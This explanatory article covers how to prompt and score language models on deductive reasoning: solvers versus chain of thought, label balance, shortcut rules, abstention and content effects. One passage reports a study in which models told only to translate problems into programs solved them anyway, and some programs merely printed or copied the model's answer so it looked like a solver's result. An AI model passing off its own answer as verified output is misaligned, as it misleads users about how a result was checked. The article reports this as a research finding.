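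Reasoning ability doesn't necessarily predict how well a model translates problems into formulas. GPT-5-nano reasoned almost perfectly in English but lost more than half its accuracy when it had to translate. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed completely because they kept trying to solve the problem instead of writing formulas.

The language a model translates into may matter as much as the model. On PrOntoQA, Gemma 3 27B scored 89.6% with Wang and colleagues' solver prompt. McGinness and Baumgartner got 100% from the smaller Gemma 3 12B, though on questions with shorter proofs. They had the model write only in rigidly structured English, such as "For all x, if x is a Cat, then x is a Mammal", which an ordinary program converted into input for Z3. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Falcon 3 (10 billion) also scored above 99% this way, using roughly a fifth to a third of the computation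 that DeepSeek-R1 needed to answer in words. When McGinness and Baumgartner replaced PrOntoQA's usual vocabulary with new words, Falcon 3 dropped to 93%, so part of its original score may have come from familiar material.

The solver had a clearer advantage on long proofs. Wang and colleagues generated three-way questions that need up to 17 steps:

| Steps | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
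| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

These questions need more than simple rule application. To prove that Mason doesn't make unfrosted cakes, one has to start from facts such as that he has no customers, infer that he sells no products and therefore bakes no cake, and rule out one side of several either-or statements. Forward chaining without contrapositives would make almost no progress.

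The solver method's scores fall on longer problems because the model has more sentences to translate, and one error in a sentence the proof needs is enough to lose it. The solver itself makes no more mistakes at 17 steps than at two. The scores for each answer fit this explanation. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver method got 98% of the Unknown questions right, but only 58% of the True ones and 56% of the False ones. Chain of thought got 94%, 43% and 29%. Wang and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the methods gave, but most were presumably Unknown.

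Two features of the test favour the solver. The questions began as formulas that a model put into English, so they translate back more easily than ordinary prose would, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The team also discarded questions on which a solver and a language model disagreed, which may have removed some of the hardest ones for either method.

### Models that solve when asked to translate

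A solver's answer can still depend on the model's own attempt at the problem, because the model writes the program that the solver runs. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to turn scheduling problems, planning problems and logic puzzles into programs, and told them not to solve the problems. In 85% of cases, the models still did at least some solving in their written reasoning.

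Usually this was only wasteful, because the program then worked out the answer again. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran copied part or all of the answer from the model's reasoning, and 47 only printed it. Testing the output won't reveal the copying when the answer is right, and when it is wrong, the user gets an ordinary reasoning error that looks like a solver's result.

Warnings in the prompt reduced the solving by about a quarter. Hiding the names and numbers until the program ran removed 97% of it without lowering accuracy. None of these tasks asked for True, False or Unknown. For a deductive question, one could try similarly having the model translate the context before it sees the query, then giving it the list of predicates to use when translating the query.

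### Which to use now

A strong reasoning model with thinking on doesn't need a prescribed proof procedure or a solver for questions like those about Anne and Ben. Clear definitions of True, False and Unknown are more useful, because a model that applies the wrong convention will also apply it when writing formulas for a solver.

A forward-chaining prompt is worth trying with a model that doesn't think before answering, provided that the prompt covers contrapositives and includes a stopping condition. It also produces a list of small inferences that a person can check one by one, though this makes the answer longer.

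A solver is most useful when the proofs are long, when there are many rules, or when many queries use the same rules, since one translation can then serve them all. It also suits cases where a person must be able to verify the result, as long as that person also reads the formulas. The text should be fairly regular, and it is best to test the model on a few translations first. The comparisons above used models from 2025, so newer ones can probably handle longer proofs before a solver is worth using.

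Comparing a solver's answers with those from a chain of thought is a sensible check, because solver systems make errors when translating the problem into formulas, while chains of thought make errors in their inferences. Agreement on True or False is fairly strong evidence that the answer is correct. Agreement on Unknown is weaker evidence, because a translation that omits a link between premises and a chain of thought that stops searching too early both produce that answer.

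## Scoring the answers against chance and shortcuts

An experimenter scores a prompt by running it on questions with known answers and counting how many the model gets right. The overall percentage can mislead, because the model may favor a label that is common among those answers or pick up on wording that tends to go with the right answer. A few extra counts can reveal both problems.

### Reading the answers

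The prompt for Anne and Ben asks for the label alone on the last line, so a scoring program only has to read that line. Searching the whole reply for the first label is riskier, because it would score "It is not true that Ben is kind, so the answer is False" as True. Unreadable replies need their own category, so accuracy is worth reporting both with them counted as wrong and with them excluded.

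Unreadable replies distort the results most when they cluster on questions with the same correct answer. Hasan and colleagues checked their Yes-or-No questions and found nearly equal rates of unreadable replies, 3.2% when the correct answer was Yes and 3.4% when it was No. The same program should also read every model's replies. When Chen and colleagues reran one of their tests with a stricter program, the result changed by 1.8 points.

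### Chance, constant answers and a cautious model

With three labels, random guessing gets a third of the questions right. Always giving the same answer gets as many right as there are questions with that label, which can be far more than a third. Suppose a test has 20 True questions, 20 False and 60 Unknown:

| | True | False | Unknown | Score | Average over labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 57 of 60 | 69% | 51.7% |
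| Even model | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 39 of 60 | 65% | 65% |
| Always Unknown | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 60 of 60 | 60% | 33.3% |

The cautious model has the best score, although it misses 70% of the answers it could have proved. The even model comes first when the accuracies for the three labels are averaged. It also comes first on the competence floor that Hasan and colleagues use, which is a model's accuracy on its worst label. The even model scores 65% on this measure, the cautious model 30% and the constant answer 0%.

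Another useful figure is how often the model is right when it answers Unknown. If all the cautious model's mistakes on True and False questions were Unknown, it gave that answer 85 times and was right 57 times, or 67%. On a test with equal numbers of each label, with the same error rate on each label, only 40% of its Unknown answers would be right.

The mix of labels can change which of two real models scores higher. Zheng and colleagues generated 2,880 questions, a third for each label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% overall and GPT-5.4 with thinking off scored 60.3%, but on the Unknown questions GPT-5.4 scored 92.0% and Claude scored 74.6%. GPT-5.4 would have scored higher overall if more than about 69% of the questions had been Unknown, with the rest split evenly between True and False.

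Researchers sometimes misjudge the chance score as well. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe scores of 52% and 55% on five-option syllogism questions as "near-random", although random guessing would score 20%.

### JustLogic by label

JustLogic's labels are nearly balanced, with 32.8% True, 32.3% False and 34.9% Unknown (which it calls Uncertain). These are the percentages that Chen and colleagues report with their chain-of-thought prompt:

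| Model | True | False | Unknown | Overall | Share answered Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.5 | 74.9 | 93.7 | 82.0 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 95.5 | 80.9 | 43.4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 95.2 | 72.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 45.1 | 92.9 | 65.6 | 55.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 54.9 | 40.1 | 96.2 | 64.6 | 56.3 |
| o1-mini | 48.4 | 46.5 | 93.6 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
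| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B | 49.2 | 46.5 | 91.8 | 61.7 | 54.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 58.1 | 46.6 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 32.7 | 94.3 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Every model is most accurate on questions whose correct answer is Unknown. GPT-5.5's accuracy on these is 10.6 points above its average for True and False questions, and GPT-4o-mini's is 65.3 points above. GPT-4o-mini got only a quarter of the True questions right, which is worse than guessing. Based on these figures, GPT-4o-mini was right about 49% of the time when it answered Unknown, and GPT-5.5 was right about 78% of the time.

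Chen and colleagues' observation that weaker models have a larger advantage on Unknown holds only roughly. Llama3-8B has the second-lowest score in the table, but its advantage is only 15 points. It answers Unknown about as often as it should, and its mistakes are spread over all three labels.

Models may give the extra Unknown answers because they stop searching too early. OpenAI o1 answered Unknown to nine of the ten questions whose proofs combine seven argument forms, although only about a third of JustLogic's questions have that answer. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar in models' replies to questions whose correct answer was False. The models tended to reason forward and look for a contradiction with the query, without trying to prove its negation, and often answered Unknown if they found no contradiction.

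More thinking reduces these errors. On Zheng and colleagues' questions whose correct answer was False, GPT-5.4 answered Unknown 87.7% of the time with thinking off and 5.7% at high effort. Turning thinking on cut DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 25.4% to 4.5%.

### Models and people

Chen and colleagues also gave JustLogic questions to 18 people, who averaged 73.0%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the test questions they were given. OpenAI o1 scored almost the same as the people, but it was tested on only 70 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 61.5 to 81.9%.

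The human average is uncertain too, with an interval of 64.7 to 80.0% based on 126 answers, seven from each person. Individual scores ranged from 43 to 100%, and four people answered all seven questions correctly. The people and the models had only 42 questions in common. On those, only DeepSeek-R1 scored significantly higher than the people after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.014). GPT-5.5 did not (p = 0.070), though it scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on the larger set.

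The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and they varied in education and familiarity with logic. The comparison therefore suggests that the best models do better than a typical paid participant, but it doesn't show how they compare with someone trained in logic who has plenty of time.

Other recent models come close to a perfect score on Zheng and colleagues' questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.0% right and GPT-5.4 got 97.4%, both at high effort. Overall scores this high hardly separate the best models, so the individual mistakes are more informative. Most of GPT-5.4's mistakes were answering Unknown when the correct answer was False, while most of Gemini's were answering True or False when the correct answer was Unknown.

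### Does offering Unknown make models use it?

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added Unknown as a third option to questions whose answer was True or False. Half the questions came from FOLIO and half from FLD, a generated set with proofs of up to 20 steps. Across DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%, and the models answered Unknown to 34.5% of the questions. On questions where Unknown was correct, they chose it 85.1% of the time.

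The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because the models may simply have stopped guessing. Suppose they could work out 59% of the answers and guessed the rest. With two options, they would guess half of the rest correctly and score about 79%. If they then answered Unknown whenever they would have guessed, they would score 59%, which almost exactly matches the actual result.

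In a second, more convincing experiment, Ling and colleagues re-asked the questions that the models had answered with Unknown, this time with only True and False as options. The models got 66% right, where guessing would get 50%. Ling and colleagues infer that the models could answer about a third of these questions without guessing, although the models might have got some of the extra right answers without being able to prove them.

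Replacing Unknown with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model's stated reason for choosing "Cerulean" was that it served "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that having a third option triggers the answer, whatever the option is called. The models may instead have inferred what a third option was probably for. In either case, rewording the label is unlikely to help much.

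Solved examples in the prompt can also change how often a model gives each answer. In *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025), models answered Unknown more often when the prompt left out the Unknown example, yet their overall accuracy was slightly higher. This is a reason to test a prompt both with and without such an example.

### When a premise is missing

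Studies of incomplete questions find the opposite problem, that models answer when they should decline to. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. They made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in a mathematics or science problem. Two models trained for reasoning declined to answer 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from.

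Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, also found that leading models declined to answer only 18.6 to 41.4% of questions with too little information. Often a model's chain of thought mentioned that information was missing, but the model answered anyway. Even after training on such questions, one Qwen3 model mentioned the missing information in 77.8% of cases and declined to answer in 63.6%.

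In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) warned models in the prompt that information might be missing. The reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, still recognized unanswerable questions less reliably than people did. These models needed at most about the first quarter of their chain of thought to identify what was missing, so most of the rest may have been unnecessary.

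Training seems to be part of the cause. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on answerable problems only. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise and the model earned rewards for pointing this out, it scored 91.5% on GSM8K and 51.7 for handling missing premises.

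These results are compatible with the overuse of Unknown on JustLogic, because the tasks are different. A word problem that asks for a number seems to imply that there is one, while a deductive prompt lists Unknown as a possible answer. On Zheng and colleagues' questions, which include that option, thinking raised accuracy on the Unknown questions from 92.0 to 99.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 76.6 to 83.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But pasting in the conditions of a grant and asking "How much can she claim?" is closer to the tasks in the studies of missing premises, so it would help to say in the prompt that the rules may not determine the answer.

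Such a warning can be too strong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model there are signs the question lacks information, and that it must stop and answer "I don't know" if it finds a gap. A prompt like this could lead to more Unknown answers whether or not anything is missing, so it also needs testing on complete questions.

### Removing the premises

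If a model can answer the questions without the context, a good score on them is weak evidence of deduction. Chen and colleagues tested for this by giving GPT-4 only the query and the possible answers. They told it to answer from its own knowledge, because otherwise the sensible answer to a query like "Anne is patient" without context would always be Unknown.

| Test set | Chance | GPT-4 without the premises |
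|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25.0% | 52.1% |
| FOLIO | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| ProofWriter | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| JustLogic | 33.3% | 33.7% |

GPT-4 got more than half of the LogiQA 2.0 questions right without seeing the premises. People wrote the questions in LogiQA 2.0 and FOLIO, and Chen and colleagues think writers tend to make the right answer agree with reality. Most of JustLogic's content is untrue, so general knowledge doesn't help with it.

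The results depend somewhat on the prompt and the model. The original prompt included a hint that each answer was about equally common. Removing the hint increased GPT-4's distance from chance from 6.7 to 9.6 points on FOLIO and from 0.4 to 2.7 points on JustLogic. With the hint, Llama3-70B scored 39.0% on JustLogic, almost 6 points above chance. If a test set's labels are unbalanced, the share of the most common label is a fairer baseline than one third.

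A test set can pass this check even if its answers can be predicted from the wording of its queries. Chen and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on JustLogic's queries without the premises, and it got 63.2% right. The classifier learned the quirks of JustLogic's wording from a whole training set, whereas GPT-4 could not learn them from a few examples.

### A rule that scores 79.6% without reasoning

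JustLogic has two such quirks. First, only Unknown queries come from outside the argument, which is the shortcut mentioned earlier. The longest run of words shared by the query and the context averages about 10 words for True and False queries, and 2.5 for Unknown ones. Second, the program nearly always wraps True and False queries in a phrase such as "The claim that ... holds true", but does so for only 37.9% of Unknown queries.

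Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that uses the first quirk. It answers Unknown if the query's content doesn't occur in the context, and otherwise chooses True or False depending on whether the query contains a negation. Negation helps distinguish the two because the program negates only about 30% of its conclusions. A False query reverses the conclusion, so about 70% of False queries should be negative.

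This rule got 79.6% of the questions right, a higher score than seven of the ten models, when it used the program's own record of which sentences match. It scored 71.8% using only the text, as a model does.

The shortcut would fail on the example about Anne and Ben. It would answer True to "Anne is a teacher", because "Anne" and "teacher" both occur in the context and the query has no negation. The correct answer is Unknown, and a model has to notice that the rule about teachers can't be reversed to get it right. The answer to "Carla owns a bicycle" would also be Unknown, but a model could find it just by checking whether the query's words occur in the context.

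To see how far the quirks had inflated the scores, Chen and colleagues rescored everyone on the questions that the rule gets wrong:

| | All questions | True and False only | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
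| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 29.0 | 43.5 |
| People | 73.0 | 67.9 | 77.8 |

All the models lose points on questions where the rule fails, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the quirks substantially inflate the weaker models' scores. But the correct answer to about nine in ten of those questions is True or False, so a model that overuses Unknown would lose points on them even if it ignored the quirks. The middle column is therefore a better comparison. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lose only 2 points against it, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gain. DeepSeek-R1 loses 8, but it answered only 350 questions, and the rule fails on perhaps 70 of them.

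The rescoring also can't show whether models recognize Unknown questions by their unfamiliar words, because the rule gets only about 20 of the 366 Unknown questions wrong, too few to test this. GPT-4o-mini at least doesn't follow the rule strictly, since it answers Unknown to more than half of the True and False questions, which the rule would almost never do.

Another of Chen and colleagues' checks has the same limitation. They paired each query with the context of a different question, and GPT-4o-mini answered Unknown to all 1,050. Careful reasoning should lead to those answers, but applying the rule would produce them too.

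Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by building Unknown queries from the properties in the premises. In one method, the premises establish that at least one of several things is true, such as "Carla or Dan is a teacher", and the query asks about one of them, such as "Carla is a teacher". In the other, the premises establish the conclusion of a rule, and the query asks about its condition, as with "Anne is a teacher". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on scored 23 and 16 points lower on these queries than on True ones. On JustLogic, every model did better on Unknown than on True, so easy Unknown queries may account for part of that advantage.

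### A checklist for a small test

1. **Balance the labels.** Use equal numbers of True, False and Unknown questions, and report accuracy for each label along with how often the model gave each answer.
2. **Build Unknown queries from the context.** Every name and property in the query should appear in the premises. Ideally, each context has one query of each kind.
3. **Balance the wording.** Negations and introductory phrases should be equally common under all three labels.
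4. **Try some simple rules first.** Score a constant answer, a word-overlap rule and a model that sees only the query. If any of them does clearly better than a third, rewrite the questions.
5. **Use fresh questions and check the labels.** A model may have seen a published test in training. A program such as JustLogic's can generate new questions, and a solver can check them. Chen and colleagues' own check disagreed with 28 of JustLogic's 7,000 labels.
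6. **Give confidence intervals.** For an accuracy p on n questions, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 questions per label, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Reducing that to 3 points takes nearly 700 questions per label.

The formula in the last item is unreliable for very small samples. Liu and colleagues report accuracies based on seven answers each. For six correct answers out of seven, the exact confidence interval runs from 42% to almost 100%.

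The best way to compare two models or prompts is to give both the same questions and count those that only one gets right. More questions still help. Chen and colleagues compared 55 pairs of models and found that 35 pairs differed significantly when they used every question both models had answered, but only 15 did when they used just the 70 questions that all the models had answered.

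## Changing the subject matter while keeping the logic

A model can score well on a balanced test partly because of what it knows about the subject. One way to check is to replace the subject's terms with symbols, invented words or terms that make a premise false. Whether a conclusion follows depends on words such as "all", "no" and "if", and on where the other words recur, so a model that works from the form of an argument should give the same answers after the change.

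With invented words, the context about Anne and Ben becomes:

> Anne is dax. Ben is fep. All dax people are blick. No blick person is fep. Every zorn is blick.

In another version, the words are familiar but one premise is false:

> Tom is a cat. Rex is a dog. All cats are reptiles. No reptile is a dog. Every snake is a reptile.

| Original query | Invented words | False content | Right answer | Answer from knowledge of animals |
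|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is patient | Anne is blick | Tom is a reptile | True | False |
| Anne is loud | Anne is fep | Tom is a dog | False | False |
| Anne is a teacher | Anne is a zorn | Tom is a snake | Unknown | False |
| Ben is kind | Ben is dax | Rex is a cat | False | False |

A model that ignored the premises and relied on zoology would answer False four times and get two questions right. Only the queries about the reptile and the snake can reveal this, because they are the only ones where zoology and the premises lead to different answers.

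Invented words prevent a model from using its knowledge of the subject, while false content makes that knowledge misleading. Invented words can be harder to read, as when ChatGPT took "atis" for "artist", so a lower score doesn't always mean that the model had been relying on knowledge. Replacing words can also change the logic accidentally. From "Ben is loud" and "Patient people are quiet", we can deduce that Ben isn't patient, but only with the unstated premise that loud people aren't quiet. That premise is lost when "loud" and "quiet" become "fep" and "glim".

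### Family relations with the rules removed

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 facts about a family and rules such as "if x is y's parent and x is female, then x is y's mother", along with worked examples that included steps. One version replaced the relation words with symbols such as r1 and r2. Another shuffled the words, so that the same rule read "if x is y's brother and x is male, then x is y's sister". A third version kept the ordinary words but left out the rules. Guessing would score about 50%.

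| Version | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 71.8 | 90.0 |
| Ordinary words, rules removed | 70.1 | 90.4 |
| Shuffled words | 48.9 | 73.4 |
| Symbols | 53.7 | 67.6 |

GPT-4 did as well without the rules as with them, so its 90% is no evidence that it used the rules in the prompt. It may still have deduced something by combining facts in the prompt with a rule it recalled from training. For example, it could have concluded that Lisa is Bob's aunt because she is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother, using a remembered rule that a mother's sister is an aunt. But a deductive prompt is supposed to test what follows from the premises it contains. When GPT-4 had to get the rules from the prompt, it scored 67.6% or 73.4%, which is better than chance but well below 90%.

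Tang and colleagues write that the models did worse with relations contrary to common sense than with symbols. That is true of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 did about six points better with the relations contrary to common sense. Losing helpful knowledge seems to have lowered GPT-4's score more than having misleading knowledge did. Replacing the people's names made little difference, presumably because names don't help to work out how people are related.

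The meaning of the words hardly mattered in Tang and colleagues' ProofWriter experiment, which tested only ChatGPT. They replaced names and properties with codes, so that "Anne is kind" became "e1 is e2". When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the scores with words and with codes differed by less than two points at every depth. When it did ask for steps, ChatGPT did better with codes, by about 8 points at depth 5.

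The two results are consistent, because knowing what an aunt is can help a model reason about family relationships, while general knowledge can't tell it whether the squirrel needs the dog. Replacing ProofWriter's words therefore removes no useful information. This is early evidence from two models that are now very old, so it can't show how much current models depend on familiar content.

### Nonsense words in newer models

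*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) made a similar comparison with nine models from 2024 and 2025. The models read several premises and chose which of six conclusions must follow. Half of the problems were in plain English and half used words from Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. For example, "A human chased a donkey that chased it" corresponds to "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it".

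Average accuracy was 81.1% in English and 82.8% in nonsense, and no model's scores differed by more than 7 points. Rabern and colleagues infer that the models don't rely on meaning when they process sentence structure. But the English sentences are as arbitrary as ProofWriter's, so the models had little knowledge to rely on. The result shows that these models can read invented words without much trouble. If a newer model does worse when nonsense words replace family relations, unfamiliar vocabulary is a less likely explanation than it was in 2023.

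Equal scores in both versions don't establish deduction either, because a shortcut that uses only an argument's form still works after the substitution. For example, the rule that exploits JustLogic's quirks relies on repeated words and negations, so it would give the same answers if every noun were nonsense. In *LogicSkills*, GPT-4o got 87% of these questions right, but when asked to describe a situation in which the premises of an invalid argument are true and its conclusion false, it succeeded only 10% of the time. Describing such situations is the skill that can establish Unknown, although the task also required a strict output format. Qwen3-32B, which wrote much longer chains of thought, succeeded 89% of the time. A later version of the paper, listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning, reports that recent reasoning models do well on all three of its tasks, which also include translation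 into logic.

### Belief bias

People's judgments of syllogisms also depend on content, an effect that Evans, Barston and Pollard described as belief bias in 1983. An invalid argument can sound right because its conclusion is true, as in "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers", and a valid one can sound wrong because its conclusion is false, as in "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk". *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta et al., 2022) reported a similar pattern in language models.

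Poddar and colleagues tested for this bias in the 14 models described earlier, whose scores did not improve with few-shot examples. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. They measured bias as accuracy where logic and plausibility agree minus accuracy where they conflict. The bias averaged 10.8 points (p = 0.028) and was positive in 12 of the 14 models. It was less than 2 points in each of the four most accurate models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6.

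The average overstates the effect of belief because the measure also picks up a preference for one answer. Poddar and colleagues count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which makes most of the agreeing syllogisms invalid (64 of 82) and most of the conflicting ones valid (58 of 78). A program that always answered "incorrect" would get 78% of the agreeing syllogisms right and 26% of the conflicting ones, for a "belief bias" of 52 points.

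The published accuracy figures allow a correction. If plausibility made no difference to a model, its gap would be

0.52 × (accuracy on invalid syllogisms − accuracy on valid ones).

| Model | Reported gap | Gap from answer preference alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 29.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
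| Kimi K2 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | 10.9 |

Across all 14 models, a preference for one answer accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points, leaving about 4. Llama 3.2 3B mostly just rejects everything, which makes its bias look like the worst in the study. Gemma 3 27B accepts too much, including more than half of the invalid syllogisms, which makes its bias look reversed. After correcting for this preference, it has one of the largest remainders. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words, which can't provoke much belief, so the effect on ordinary content may be larger than these remainders.

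The same preference can make a model look robust. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism 92% of the time, as often as DeepSeek V3.1. But it got only 59% of the syllogisms right, while DeepSeek V3.1 got 96% right.

### A competition on separating content from form

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to content effects. Competitors had to build systems that judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of plausibility. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

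SemEval measures the effect of plausibility more carefully than Poddar and colleagues do. It compares accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments separately for valid and invalid arguments. But its "total content effect" averages this with the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, which again reflects a preference for one answer. A system that always answered "invalid" would have a large total content effect even though content had no influence on its answers.

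Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect combined score of 100 on the English task by taking the content out. Their system uses pattern matching and a language model to reduce each syllogism to its form, such as "All B are C, all A are B, so all A are C", and looks the form up in a table of the 24 that are classically valid. The table can't be biased, because it contains no robins or whales. (Nine of the 24 forms are valid only if the classes have members, which first-order logic doesn't assume, so a solver would reject them unless somebody added that premise.)

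*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also describes a method that abstracts the structure first, and reports a substantial reduction in content effects. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the small model Qwen3 4B reasoned poorly and showed a high content effect on its own, but was useful for translating syllogisms into formulas for a prover. The paper also warns that on a small test, the ranking formula can greatly lower an accurate system's score because of a small content effect. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports much less content bias after training small models on a mixture of English and logical notation, but a best score of only 27.8%.

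The competition shows that it's possible to remove content effects from a system. It provides less evidence about whether a model can disregard content, since the best entry used a table instead of a model for the inference.

### Counterintuitive sentences

DivLogicEval, a multiple-choice test, uses longer arguments. Chung and colleagues generated formulas such as "if A or B, then C" and replaced the letters with unrelated everyday sentences. GPT-4 Turbo answered 32.2% of the questions correctly with the sentences and 39.1% with the letters. Guessing would score 25%. The gap was wider when the model was given three solved examples, with scores of 27.2% for sentences and 38.1% for letters.

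Chung and colleagues suggest that the counterintuitive connections between sentences hurt GPT-4 Turbo. But they also sometimes used different sentences for the same letter to vary the language. A model then has to recognize that two sentences mean the same thing or contradict each other, which is obvious with letters. And since GPT-4 Turbo got only 39% right with letters, odd content can't have been its main problem.

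OpenAI's o1-preview did better, at 51.3%, but answered only the first 40 questions. Four graduate students averaged 86.7% on 60 questions, which shows that people can handle such content. But they were not typical, because all four studied computer science or engineering, and Chung and colleagues admitted only those who had scored above 80% on true-or-false questions written in symbols.

### Familiar words with new meanings

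A harder test redefines the logical words. Suppose the prompt for Anne and Ben adds: "In these statements, 'all' means 'no' and 'no' means 'all'." The context now implies that no kind people are patient and that all patient people are loud. "Anne is patient" and "Anne is a teacher" become False, and "Anne is loud" and "Ben is kind" become Unknown, so a model that kept to the usual meanings would get all four wrong.

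Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tried something similar in a small study from February 2026. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro 30 questions about digital logic, some of which redefined an operator or a circuit component. One said that AB, which normally means "A and B", was to mean "A or B", and asked for a simpler form of an expression. ChatGPT and Gemini simplified it under the usual meaning. Claude followed that definition but rejected another, which described a NAND gate as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. (A real NAND gate gives 0 then.)

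The paper's title makes these mistakes sound more common than they were. The three models scored 86%, 86% and 71% on the redefinition questions, or four mistakes in 21 answers. Thota and colleagues recorded one answer per question, so another run might give a different count. The study shows that good models still make such mistakes, but it doesn't show how often.

There is much more data in Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of the programming language C, along with formal rules for executing them, and asked for the final value of every variable. This is close to deduction, because the rules and the program determine each value. In one version the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". In another,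 they replaced the operators with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that models have rarely seen. These are some of the scores on 162 programs written by people:

| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar letters | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, asked for steps | 65 | 27 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked for steps | 77 | 48 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |
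| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

Unlike Tang and colleagues' experiment, the comparison separates the effect of unfamiliar symbols from the effect of rules that contradict what a model has learned. The reasoning models did fairly well with symbols that were almost entirely unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity was a minor problem. Several of them failed almost completely when the symbols were familiar but the rules contradicted what the models had learned. They could read the rules, since most of the models matched single rules to English descriptions almost perfectly.

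The failures also depended on notation. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in a different formal system, QwQ 32B's score with swapped meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A low score in one notation therefore doesn't measure a fixed limit on a model's ability to follow unusual rules.

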